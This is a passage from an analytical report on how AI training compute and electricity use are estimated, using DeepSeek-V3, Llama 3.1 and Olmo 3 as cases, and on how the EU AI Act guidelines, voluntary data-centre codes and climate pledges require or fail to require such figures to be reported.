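Most outsiders have chip-hours or a token count, but not both, and they almost never have a measured utilisation. Two more runs show what a reasonable guess for utilisation might be. The software developer Simon Willison compared DeepSeek's chip-hours with those for Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives detailed records for the other run, which is from Olmo 3, a family of open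 models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

| Run | GPU-hours | Compute by the formula (FLOP) | Compute at peak speed (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.79 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 33% |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 1.05 million | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 31% |

A utilisation guess of one-third would have worked well for all three, but *Thomson* shows that it doesn't work everywhere. Its developers trained on newer B200 chips and estimated the compute of their large model at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 65% of what the chips could have done at peak speed. They had measured utilisation at each stage while training a smaller model and applied those values to the large one. A flat assumption of 30% would have given less than half as much compute. The report calls 30% "conservative",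 but a low guess makes the total smaller, so it is the riskier choice for a company that wants to know whether it has crossed a legal limit.

Utilisation in the formula means the share of a chip's peak speed, but monitoring software commonly reports the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. That second figure can be close to 100% while the chip performs arithmetic at a third of its peak speed. The guidelines call for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without explaining the difference, so a provider that used the figure from its monitoring software could report three times the actual compute.

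A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. DeepSeek performed much of V3's arithmetic in 8-bit format, in which the H800's peak is twice as high as in 16-bit. Measured against the 8-bit peak, the run's utilisation was about 17%. For the same reason, GPU-hours give only a loose upper limit on compute. At the 16-bit peak, the run could not have exceeded 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. At the 8-bit peak, the limit doubles to 2.0 × 10²⁵, so GPU-hours alone can't establish whether the run crossed the threshold.

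### From chip-hours to electricity

The usual estimate of electricity also starts from chip-hours:

Electricity (kWh) = GPU-hours × average power per chip (kW) × PUE

The 1.07 GWh estimate for DeepSeek-V3 in *Position* comes from this formula, with 350 watts per chip and a PUE of 1.1. The formula omits the electricity used by a server's ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. PUE doesn't add it because it is part of the IT load. Morrison and colleagues therefore multiply chip power by 1.74 before they apply the PUE, a factor they took from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing.

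The table starts with the 1.07 GWh estimate and changes one assumption in each row. The second row uses 620 watts, the lower of the two averages Morrison and colleagues recorded while pretraining Olmo 3 on H100 chips. Those chips have the same 700-watt rating as DeepSeek's.

| Power per chip | Server overhead | PUE | Electricity for DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 W | Not counted | 1.1 | 1.07 GWh |
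| 620 W | Not counted | 1.1 | 1.90 GWh |
| 620 W | × 1.74 | 1.1 | 3.31 GWh |
| 620 W | × 1.74 | 1.2 | 3.61 GWh |
| 700 W | × 1.74 | 1.2 | 4.07 GWh |

The highest result is almost four times the lowest. PUE, the only one of these factors that operators regularly publish, has the smallest effect. The power per chip and the server overhead each change the result by a factor of about 1.75.

The figure of 350 watts per chip is probably too low. *Position* is inconsistent about where it comes from, since one table lists 350 watts as the H800's rated power, while the worked example takes it as half of a 700-watt rating. The paper generally assumes that chips draw 60–80% of their rated power, but it goes below that range for DeepSeek-V3 because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. That is a weak reason, because a chip that applies fewer parameters to each token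 moves on to the next one sooner. The paper tests its assumptions and finds that the run could have emitted between 301 and 984 tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a middle estimate of 548. But none of those cases includes the servers' overhead, and even the highest implies only 1.64 GWh of electricity.

If DeepSeek's servers behaved like those that trained Olmo 3, the run used about 3.3 to 3.6 GWh. Nobody outside the company can confirm this. The H800's slower links may have made the chips wait more and draw less power, and the factor of 1.74 is an estimate that may not apply to DeepSeek's machines.

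### Rated power and measured power

Many published estimates use the manufacturer's power rating instead of the chips' actual draw. Morrison and colleagues say that Meta, in its reports on the Llama models, assumed the chips drew 100% of their rating throughout training. They recorded each chip's power draw themselves, more than once a second, and found that the error varies between stages of training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. In fine-tuning it learns from example answers, and in preference optimisation it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, one group of chips generates answers and another group updates the model according to how well those answers scored.

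| Stage of Olmo 3 training | Power per chip | Share of the 700 W rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 620–649 W | 89–93% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 560–660 W | 80–94% |
| Preference optimisation | 272–361 W | 39–52% |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | about 600 W (estimated) | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 130–220 W | 19–31% |

During reinforcement learning, using rated power would have overstated the energy use of the chips that update the model by a factor of three to five, because they sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for the chips generating answers to finish. For all the final training runs, though, rated power would have given 2.17 GWh instead of 1.95, an error of only 11%, because pretraining used most of the energy. Rated power is a reasonable substitute for measured power in runs that are mostly pretraining, but it will become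 less reliable as developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning.

The Olmo 3 records also show that power does not fall in proportion to utilisation. During pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model, the chips ran at about 31% of their peak arithmetic rate while drawing 93% of their rated power. A chip that is waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity, so scaling the power rating down by arithmetic utilisation gives an energy figure that is far too low.

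For models whose developers disclosed no running time, *Hugging Carbon* divides FLOP by the chip's speed and its utilisation to get hours, then multiplies the hours by the rated power and the same utilisation. The two utilisation terms cancel, so the energy estimate is the same whether the chips ran at 30% or 90%. Using the H100's peak speed, the method gives 0.23 GWh for the chips that pretrained the larger Olmo 3 model, about a third of the 0.68 GWh calculated from the power records. *Hugging Carbon* also adds a factor for restarts, debugging and warm-up, but this would have to triple the running time to close the gap.

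Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between operations and energy. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the chips that updated the model processed about 18.7 billion tokens. If the generating chips produced each of those tokens once, at 2 FLOP per parameter, generation used about 72 MWh for every 10²¹ operations, compared with 1.2 MWh in pretraining. Each operation therefore used about 60 times as much electricity, because a model generates its answers one token at a time and the chips spend most of each step fetching data from memory instead of calculating.

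Researchers still disagree about whether FLOP are a useful guide to energy use. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) reports one experiment on image-recognition models in which FLOP and energy use were closely related among models of the same design but hardly related across designs. A FLOP count can therefore help compare two similar pretraining runs, but it is a poor basis for estimating electricity use if the analyst doesn't know what kind of training the developer did.

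### Which work belongs to the run

The calculations so far have taken the number of chip-hours as given, but developers have to decide which hours to count. DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours cover the official training of V3 but not the research that came before it. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the company tested 8-bit training on two models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, before using it in V3. Those tests also used electricity, and V3 could hardly have been trained so cheaply without them.

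Developers face similar questions about what to count at every stage. A developer may have to restart a run that crashed, or abandon one that went wrong after a week. It may generate millions of practice problems with another model and discard most of them. It may reserve a cluster for three months and keep it busy for two. The idle chips still draw power, but a developer that counts only the hours of completed jobs will leave that power out. Two developers with identical electricity bills could make these choices honestly and still publish figures that differ by several times.

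*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* is the most complete attempt so far to count everything. Morrison and colleagues tracked the development of Olmo 3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size came in two versions, an ordinary chatbot model (Instruct) and a reasoning model (Think), which works through a problem at length before it answers. The institute trained the models on a cluster of H100 chips in Texas. The count included hyperparameter searches (trials of different training settings), tests of different data mixtures, and failed runs.

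| Work on Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | 1.9 GWh |
| Development | 6.85 million | 8.3 GWh |
| Generating synthetic data | 4.87 million (on different chips) | 2.0 GWh |
| Total | | 12.3 GWh |

Development took 82.2% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours on the Texas cluster. Its share was 68.5% in pretraining, because the final pretraining runs were large compared with the experiments before them. It exceeded 90% in each later stage, because the final runs were short and the researchers tried many versions. An earlier study led by Morrison put development at about half of total compute, but that study dealt mainly with pretraining, and a pipeline with more stages has more settings to search through.

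The reasoning version of the larger model used 17 times as much electricity in its final stages of training as the chatbot version, 98 MWh against 6 MWh. Generating answers for reinforcement learning made up 87% of the 98 MWh. Both amounts are small next to the 1,515 MWh used to train their shared base model. Reinforcement learning accounts for a larger share when experiments are included, at about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total on the Texas cluster.

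Some parts of the 12.3 GWh are more reliable than others. The researchers measured the power of the H100 chips, but not of the rest of the servers or the building. They took the PUE of 1.2 from the data centre company and the server overhead factor from Epoch AI. Most of the synthetic data was generated on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee with AMD chips, for which the researchers assumed 200 watts per processor. Applying the Texas cluster's PUE, server overhead and grid emissions to Frontier exactly reproduces the published emissions for that work, so the 2.0 GWh is a rough estimate. The share of GPU-hours that went into development does not rely on any of these assumptions, and it is the study's strongest result.

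It is less certain whether that share holds at larger companies. Epoch AI estimated from financial disclosures that final training runs account for 10–23% of research computing expenditure at three major AI companies, and the 18% for Olmo 3 falls inside that range. But Epoch AI's estimate measures spending rather than chip-hours, and a company's research budget also pays for work that never leads to a model. If development had taken the same share of compute for DeepSeek's V3 as for Olmo 3, V3 would have taken about 15.7 million GPU-hours in all, instead of 2.8 million.

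Development is hard to count because an experiment on training settings may help the next three models as well as the current one, and no rule exists for dividing its compute and energy among them. Morrison and colleagues ask developers to publish at least a simple multiplier next to the figure for the final run, such as a statement that development used 4.6 times as much as the final training. That seems the best available compromise, because readers can see both numbers and choose the one they need.

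### How the European Commission counts

The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 give two definitions of training compute, which apply only to deciding which models fall under the AI Act's rules. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute that contributed directly to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model may pose systemic risk, providers must count cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

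| Work | Included in cumulative compute? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning of the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded data | Yes |
| Training of earlier models whose weights (parameters) the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training of a "parent" model from which the new model learns by distillation | No |
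| Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Under the European Commission's rule on synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10 must count the operations used to generate all 100. While the EU was preparing its rules, at least one company lobbied against counting synthetic data, arguing that developers rarely use a whole generated dataset and cannot isolate the compute behind the part they keep. Counting all the generated data removes the need to isolate that compute. However, developers must keep logs of every job that produced data, which may be difficult if several teams share a dataset.

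The Commission's rules are more lenient on distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. DeepSeek used distillation to pass reasoning skills from its R1 models to V3. Under the rules, the compute that trained R1 would not count towards V3, but the compute used to generate R1's answers for V3 would, unless DeepSeek had published those answers. Leaving out the original model's training compute keeps one training run from counting towards many models, but it also means that a strong distilled model can have a low compute figure.

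In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended counting by default all compute that contributes directly to parameter updates in the released model, with specific exclusions. They acknowledged that their advice rested on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, because DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared details of its training. They also warned that techniques such as self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts, make it harder to tell training from ordinary use. Generating answers used most of the energy in the final training stages of Olmo 3's reasoning model, but under a strict reading of "directly" it would not count, because it does not itself update any parameters.

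Most of the electricity used for Olmo 3 falls outside even the wider definition. The guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as the development runs that showed the researchers which settings to use. If the institute publishes its synthetic data, as it usually does with its training data, the compute that generated them is excluded too. That would leave only the 1.49 million GPU-hours of the final runs, which used less than a sixth of the 12.3 GWh. This is sensible for the AI Act's purpose, because a failed experiment does not make a model more dangerous. But anyone who calculates a model's energy footprint from its AI Act compute figure will leave out most of the electricity.

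Providers may use either counting method, or another one, and must document their assumptions and uncertainties. They count every operation equally, whether it is in 8-bit or 16-bit format. The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's "best judgement", to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin partly because some providers must make their estimate before training has finished. The 6-FLOP formula would pass for DeepSeek-V3, since even the higher measured count is 26% above it. Assuming a flat 30% utilisation would have fallen far outside this margin for the large Thomson model. If a provider reports a figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be on either side of the legal threshold. For example, a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ could have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵.

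An annex applies the methods to eight unnamed models with roughly one billion to a few billion parameters. The Commission used the 6-FLOP formula for six of them. For the other two, it took the GPU-hours from the developer's documentation and assumed a utilisation of 50%, without giving a reason. One of these two, a language model trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips, has the highest total of the eight, 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the one-third utilisation of the DeepSeek, Llama and Olmo runs, its total would be 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The annex does not calculate any model's compute by both methods, so providers cannot see from it how much the results can differ.

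## What do the voluntary codes for data centres require?

Data centre operators can calculate their PUE, and AI developers the energy used in a training run, without sharing the results. Voluntary codes are one way to get companies to share them. Data centre companies can choose among an EU programme from 2008, an industry pact from 2021 and two pledges from 2026. Only the 2008 programme requires every participating operator to submit energy readings each year, and it keeps those readings confidential.

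### The EU Code of Conduct for Data Centres

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs the EU's voluntary code for data centres. The Commission's *EU Code of Conduct on Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2016) sets out the terms for operators, and its newer guide for applicants, *European Code of Conduct on Data Centre Energy Efficiency*, describes two roles. Participants run data centres, or equipment inside them, and commit to reporting energy use and adopting certain efficiency practices. Endorsers, such as equipment makers, commit to supporting the code through their products, information or training.

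The code covers everything from large dedicated sites to server rooms in office buildings. The EU's legal reporting duty starts at 500 kilowatts, so the code may be the only scheme under which smaller operators report energy data.

To join with an existing site, an operator measures the site's energy use for at least a month and carries out an energy audit or assessment. The audit looks for ways the site could save energy and is not an outside check on the figures. The operator then sends the code's secretariat a form listing the practices it already follows and an action plan for those it will adopt within three years. The secretariat has 40 days to approve the application or explain a refusal. A new site must already follow all the practices expected of its type of operator, so it needs no action plan.

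The practices come from a long list that the Joint Research Centre updates, and Acton, Booth and Paci (2025) compiled the March 2025 edition. An operator that cannot adopt an expected practice may explain why, and may substitute another that saves a similar amount of energy. In colocation, the landlord and tenant each adopt the practices they control and recommend the rest to the other. A landlord might improve its cooling and encourage tenants to switch off idle servers, but it doesn't have to ensure that they do.

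Participants log the energy use of the whole site and of its IT equipment at least monthly. By 28 February they send the Joint Research Centre the previous year's readings, together with the IT load the site can support. Reporting temperatures and the hours of cooling without compressors is optional. The guidelines place the IT meter at the output of the UPS, as does the EU's 2024 regulation. The code's ratio is the inverse of PUE, IT energy divided by total energy, so a PUE of 1.20 becomes 83%. Operators in shared buildings often cannot separate the data centre's cooling from the offices'. They can send the readings they have, with an explanation and a plan for better metering, so some participants may report too little to calculate either ratio.

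Sites are expected to become more efficient over time, but the guidelines set no minimum. A site with a PUE of 1.9 could remain a participant for years if it carried out its action plan and filed its reports. Any site that stopped filing would lose its participant status, even if its PUE were 1.1.

Companies can also choose between signing up a single building and making a company-wide commitment, which requires a significant share of their sites to comply over time. The guidelines give 40% of servers or floor space as an example of such a share, so a company could call itself a participant with more than half of its floor space outside the code.

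The Joint Research Centre lists participants and their type of operator on its website, but never publishes energy data or practices for individual sites. It may use the data only in anonymous form, combined from several data centres. The guidelines promise that the code's energy savings will be "monitored and reported in a fully transparent manner", but this can only apply to the combined results. Confidentiality presumably makes operators more willing to file, but it also prevents customers and local authorities from using the filings to compare sites.

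Participation creates no legally binding obligations, and a participant can leave at any time without penalty. If a participant fails to carry out its plan or to report, the Joint Research Centre tries to settle the matter amicably and can then end its participation. The Centre cannot impose fines, so the most it can do is remove the participant from the list.

About a year after the launch, over 60 data centres had signed up and 70 more were in the pipeline (Murray, *Green data centre code of conduct breaks through 100MW mark*). That count is too old to show how much of the industry takes part now, but operators are still joining. The colocation company Global Switch (2025) announced that all its European data centres, in Amsterdam, Frankfurt, London, Madrid and Paris, had been approved as participants.

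The list of practices now has more legal weight than the code itself. Acton and colleagues note that the list is mentioned in the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and is a reference document for the data centre section of the EU Taxonomy, which defines the economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable. A company that has never joined the code may therefore still need to work through the list to satisfy investors.

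### The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact

Two trade associations, Cloud Infrastructure Services Providers in Europe (CISPE) and the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), launched the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact in January 2021 with 25 operators and 17 associations. Any company that owns or operates a data centre in the EU can join, as can trade associations that represent operators. In June 2025 the Pact counted over 100 operators and 29 associations, but its home page gives "over 100" as the total for both, so the number of companies is somewhere around 100, or a little below.

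Unlike the Commission's code, the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact sets numerical targets, which appear on the *Working Groups* page of its website.

| Subject | Target | Which sites | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | Annual PUE of 1.3 in cool climates and 1.4 in warm ones, at full capacity | New sites above 50 kW | 1 January 2025 |
| | Same | Existing sites above 50 kW | 1 January 2030 |
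| Clean energy | 75% of electricity matched by renewable or hourly carbon-free energy | All | 31 December 2025 |
| | 100% | All | 31 December 2030 |
| Water | WUE of at most 0.4 litres per kWh, by design | New sites at full capacity in cool climates that use drinking water in water-stressed areas | 1 January 2025 |
| | Same | Existing sites that replace a cooling system | 31 December 2040 |

Operators also agreed to repair or reuse more of their servers and to explore reusing heat, but have put no number on either.

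The conditions in the third column limit what the targets require. Because the PUE target applies at full capacity, a site with a PUE of 1.20 when full and 1.44 at quarter load meets it, even if it runs at quarter load for years. The water target does not cover new sites that use river water or are in regions with plenty of rain. Existing sites that keep their old cooling systems never have to meet it, even after 2040. Members can also adjust the water limit for climate, water stress and type of water.

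The PUE and WUE targets are moderate by the scale of the Commission's proposed label, which would give a C to a PUE of 1.3, a D to a PUE of 1.4 and a C to a WUE of 0.4. The clean energy target looks stricter, but as worded, its hourly condition applies only to carbon-free energy. An operator can apparently count all the renewable certificates it buys over the year towards the target, whenever the power was generated.

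Operators set these targets themselves. *Climate Neutral Data Center Pact Governance* (2025) requires at least 65% of the operators voting to support a new or changed target. The Pact meets the Commission twice a year, but the Commission has no vote.

### What happened to the Pact's audits

The Pact originally required signatories to certify by 1 July 2023 that they were complying with it, with 2022 as the first measurement year, and to report again every four years, according to EUDCA's *Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact*. Operators that joined later had to complete an audit using data from the calendar year after their first anniversary.

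In the first round, 95% of the first cohort of signatories earned certification, and together they held nearly 75% of Europe's data centre capacity. Digitalisation World's *CNDCP announces first certifications of adherence* reports that the certificates confirmed that companies had the processes and measures in place to collect the necessary data and meet the targets by 2030. This is narrower than the assurance "against the Pact targets" that the Pact's 2025 rules describe. A company could pass without having reached any of the targets, none of which was yet due in 2022. The Pact presented the results of a second round to the Commission in October 2024.

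The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact then ended compulsory audits. It argued in a press release dated 11 June, *New Era For Climate Neutral Data Center Pact* (2025), that audits would duplicate the reports that operators must now file under the Energy Efficiency Directive. "The era of self-regulation has passed," said Matt Pullen, who chairs its board. New members sign a pledge to meet the targets. They can still apply for certification, which allows them to display a "certified" logo for three years. Members without certification may use the ordinary logo.

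The legal filings do not fit the Pact's targets well, although avoiding duplicate reports is a reasonable aim. The Pact covers sites between 50 and 500 kW, which have no legal duty to report. Filings under the directive give a site's actual PUE for the year, so they don't show whether a half-empty new site with a PUE of 1.44 meets the Pact's target. Until this year's rule change, WUE in the filings was also based on all the water a site took in, while the Pact's limit concerns sites that use drinking water. The filings go to a government database that publishes no figures for individual sites. The EU label will not show any site's grades before August 2027.

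The change came five months after the targets for new buildings fell due and six months before the 75% clean energy target did, at the end of 2025. No member had to have its performance on the clean energy target audited. The Pact's website marks clean energy and water as "Achieved" and energy efficiency as "Ongoing", but gives no percentages for what members achieved. The clean energy entry includes the 100% target for 2030 and the water entry includes a deadline in 2040, so "Achieved" probably means that the working group has finished drafting the targets. Most members may well have met the 75% target on paper, since most sites in the first EU reporting round claimed renewable energy for their whole year's use, but the Pact has published nothing that would confirm it.

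Members of the Pact promise only their best efforts, but a majority of its board can remove one that fails to show "suitable commitment". The board consists of six representatives of trade associations and operators. Before removing a member, it must explain its reasons in writing, allow at least 30 days for an appeal and consider whether outside business conditions caused the failure. Members can resign at any time, and the Pact must take their names off its list within 30 days.

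### The Antalya AI Pledge

The Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge deals with AI's whole environmental footprint, including model training. Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, launched it on 16 November 2026 at COP31, the UN climate conference Turkey was hosting. Two months earlier, the conference's president, Murat Kurum, had said that companies should be "transparent about their energy use", according to The Straits Times' *Turkey launches AI initiative ahead of COP31 climate summit*.

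The final text is softer, with objectives that are "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and "create no new obligations", as quoted in The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026). Governments, companies, universities and campaign groups can all endorse it, and endorsers outside government must choose at least one commitment from a list. The pledge covers clean power and efficient infrastructure, responsible design and purchasing, assessment and reporting, and support for developing countries. On reporting, endorsers are to help advance the assessment of AI's footprint using "standardized methodologies", according to *COP31’s Antalya AI Pledge to tackle artificial intelligence’s climate footprint* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM.

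Endorsers choose their own commitments, so a company can sign without agreeing to disclose anything, and most did. *COP31／首份AI氣候承諾正式公布 台企觀望中、美中政府都缺席*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, counted the choices of the 73 non-government endorsers on launch day.

| Commitment | Endorsers that chose it (of 73) |
|---|---|
| Train people in AI skills | 47 |
| Ask suppliers to disclose | 32 |
| Disclose the impact of their own AI | 18 |
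| Provide funding | 7 |

More endorsers were willing to ask their suppliers for figures than to publish their own. Even the 18 have a lot of freedom in what they report unless the organisers specify a method. A developer with Olmo 3's records could report 1.9 GWh for the final training runs or 12.3 GWh for all the work, and either figure would count as disclosure.

Sources disagree on whether endorsers must report their progress. A Taiwanese company told 聯合新聞網 that they must submit a progress report every year. According to The Rio Times, they are only invited to take stock at each UN climate conference until 2030, starting with COP32 in late 2027. The ITU publishes the list of endorsers, and the pledge has no penalty for those that do nothing.

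Launch-day counts ranged from 80 endorsers, including seven governments, to 90, including nine. According to Discover Magazine (2026), 11 governments had signed by the end of the conference: Algeria, Andorra, Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Luxembourg, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Korea, Turkey and Uganda. The United States and China, which have most of the world's leading AI developers, had not signed. China's Alibaba was the only large technology company to sign. Most of the 43 companies on the launch-day list were telecoms firms or young businesses working on sustainability.

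At the launch, an Alibaba Cloud executive said that clean power supplied 73.6% of the electricity in the company's self-built data centres in its 2026 financial year. This self-reported figure leaves out any halls that Alibaba rents, and in the reported remarks the executive did not explain how the company counts clean power.

Critics have focused on accountability. Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, said in a statement quoted by Discover Magazine that the pledge sets the right direction but "lacks the accountability mechanisms" to change what countries and companies do. Jill McArdle of the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels called its promises vague and warned that it could give large technology companies a green image, according to UA.News' *Turkey launches AI climate initiative in Antalya*. Her warning applies to few companies so far, because almost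 none of the large ones have signed. Julie Cerqueira of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that "voluntary standards alone are not enough".

Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, answered that the organisers were happy with the existing signatories and wanted to start a movement. He said that many cloud companies were already ITU members, that the agency would keep talking to them, and that he expected more to join before COP32. This does not answer Tachovsky's objection, since adding signatories would not make any of them report. The World Resources Institute sees the first stocktake at COP32 as a chance to add real accountability. For that to work, the organisers would have to ask for figures in a common format well before the conference.

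### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026, seven companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which concerns who pays for electricity. They pledged to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation to meet their data centres' needs and to pay for the grid upgrades those sites require. According to TechInformed, they also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, pay those rates whether or not they use the power, and coordinate with grid operators to make their backup generators available in emergencies.

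The White House pledge is non-regulatory, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*, and it sets no common reporting format or schedule. One speaker at the signing, quoted in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), said the companies were "making themselves accountable" to the president and the American people, but the pledge gives the public no agreed figures with which to hold them to account.

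Checking the promise would require, at a minimum, records of each site's electricity use over time, the new power plants the company paid for and when they opened, and the utility's spending on grid upgrades, including the share the company covered. The companies and their utilities hold this information but usually treat contracts as confidential.

Even with those records, the promise to meet a data centre's energy needs is open to interpretation. If a signatory's site draws a steady 100 MW and the company pays for a new solar farm that produces as much electricity over the year, the site still relies on other power plants at night. If the region is short of power in the evening, somebody has to pay for more capacity. Whether households are protected from that cost depends on the rates the company negotiated, which an annual energy total would not show.

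### A planned EU agreement

The European Commission is preparing a different kind of voluntary agreement, between data centre operators, grid operators, energy providers and public authorities. It announced the plan in a non-binding roadmap on 3 June 2026, the same day a declaration of intent on data centres was signed. The model text is due before the end of the year. Legal 500 expects it to cover grid planning and connection, clean energy purchases, waste heat, energy and water efficiency, and flexibility (adjusting a site's demand to suit the grid).

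This agreement could produce more useful figures than a general pledge, because the parties that need the data would help negotiate it. For example, a grid operator could make a connection depend on regular readings of a site's peak demand. The model text will probably leave such terms to local negotiation, so its effect will depend on how many data centre operators sign and what each grid operator asks for.

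### How the codes compare

| | EU Code of Conduct | Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact | Antalya AI Pledge | Ratepayer Protection Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Commission's Joint Research Centre | Trade associations and operators | Turkey's COP31 presidency and the ITU | White House |
| Who has signed | Data centre operators, with suppliers as endorsers | About 100 operators, plus trade associations | 11 governments and dozens of organisations | Seven US companies |
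| Numerical targets | None | PUE, water, clean energy | None | None |
| Figures signatories must send | Monthly site and IT energy, once a year | None since 2025 beyond legal filings | None, unless they choose disclosure | None |
| What the public sees | List of participants, anonymous totals | List of members, "certified" logos | List of endorsers | List of signatories |
| If a signatory fails | Joint Research Centre can end participation | Board can vote to remove it | No penalty | No penalty |

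None of the four schemes requires a signatory to publish the electricity use of a single site or a single training run.

### Why companies sign or stay out

Operators have a financial reason to join the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact. Digitalisation World's *Aruba adheres to Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact*, about an Italian cloud company, suggests that audited environmental credentials may help operators get low-cost green funding. This incentive was stronger when the Pact required audits, because membership alone no longer shows lenders that anyone has checked a company's figures. The EU Taxonomy gives companies a similar reason to follow the practices in the Commission's code. *Green Data Centers* (2026), by the international law firm Jones Day, explains that data centres can qualify as sustainable investments if they meet specific efficiency criteria.

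Influence over regulation matters at least as much. When the colocation company Equinix helped found the Pact, it presented the move as a response to pressure. Equinix's *The Path to Climate Neutral Data Centers Just Got Clearer in Europe* (2021) noted that the industry faced a deadline for climate neutrality 20 years ahead of the EU's own. The Pact says that its targets have shaped European rules, and it now offers the Commission advice on the next ones. A German industry alliance gave a similar reason for staying in. In eco's *Alliance for the Strengthening of Digital Infrastructures in Germany Reinforces Commitment*, its representative on the board, Lukas Steiner, argued that the Pact is becoming more important because EU countries interpret the Energy Efficiency Directive differently. These are sensible business reasons, but none requires a company to publish more data.

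Taiwanese firms that stayed out of the Antalya pledge told 聯合新聞網 that they were not opposed to it, but needed time for a full assessment because it covers a lot of ground and involves yearly reports. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, which also stayed out, did not respond when asked for comment, according to The Korea Times' *COP31 AI pledge fails to lure US Big Tech*.

Amazon declined to discuss the pledge and pointed to its own goals of reaching net-zero carbon emissions by 2040 and cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Carbon intensity is emissions per unit of electricity, so if Amazon's consumption tripled over those years, it could meet the intensity target and still emit 5% more from electricity than in 2019.

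## What does the EU code for AI models require on compute and energy?

The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to document each model's training compute and energy use. Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (GPAI Code) is one way to show that they comply. AI developers therefore have less freedom than data centre operators, who can stay out of the voluntary codes with few consequences.

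Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, on which providers can record their compute and energy figures. Providers keep their completed forms to themselves unless the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models, requests entries.

### Duties that apply with or without a signature

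Article 53 of the Act (current text in the European Commission's *Article 53*) requires providers to keep technical documentation on each model and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Annex XI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, lists the minimum contents. These include the computing resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If providers don't know the energy consumption, they may base the figure on the computing resources used. The annex sets no unit, precision or method for these figures.

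Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. These providers must also document safety evaluations, adversarial testing and, where applicable, system architecture, but Annex XI doesn't require any additional information from them on compute or energy.

Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which gives companies that follow it a legal presumption of conformity. The code gives less protection, as its objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would by other routes. A provider that does not sign must still document its model's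 energy use and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information do not have to draw up this documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. Olmo 3 probably qualifies for this exemption. A model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would not qualify even if it met the other conditions, because that is above the threshold for systemic risk.

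### What goes on the form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, by Oliver and Bommasani, requires signatories to record everything that the form covers, either on the form or in a document of their own, by the time they place a model on the EU market. They must update the record when the model changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. The table shows the compute and energy fields. National authorities obtain their version through the AI Office.

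| Field | Version for the AI Office | Version for national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | A range: under 1 month, 1–3, 3–6 or over 6 months |
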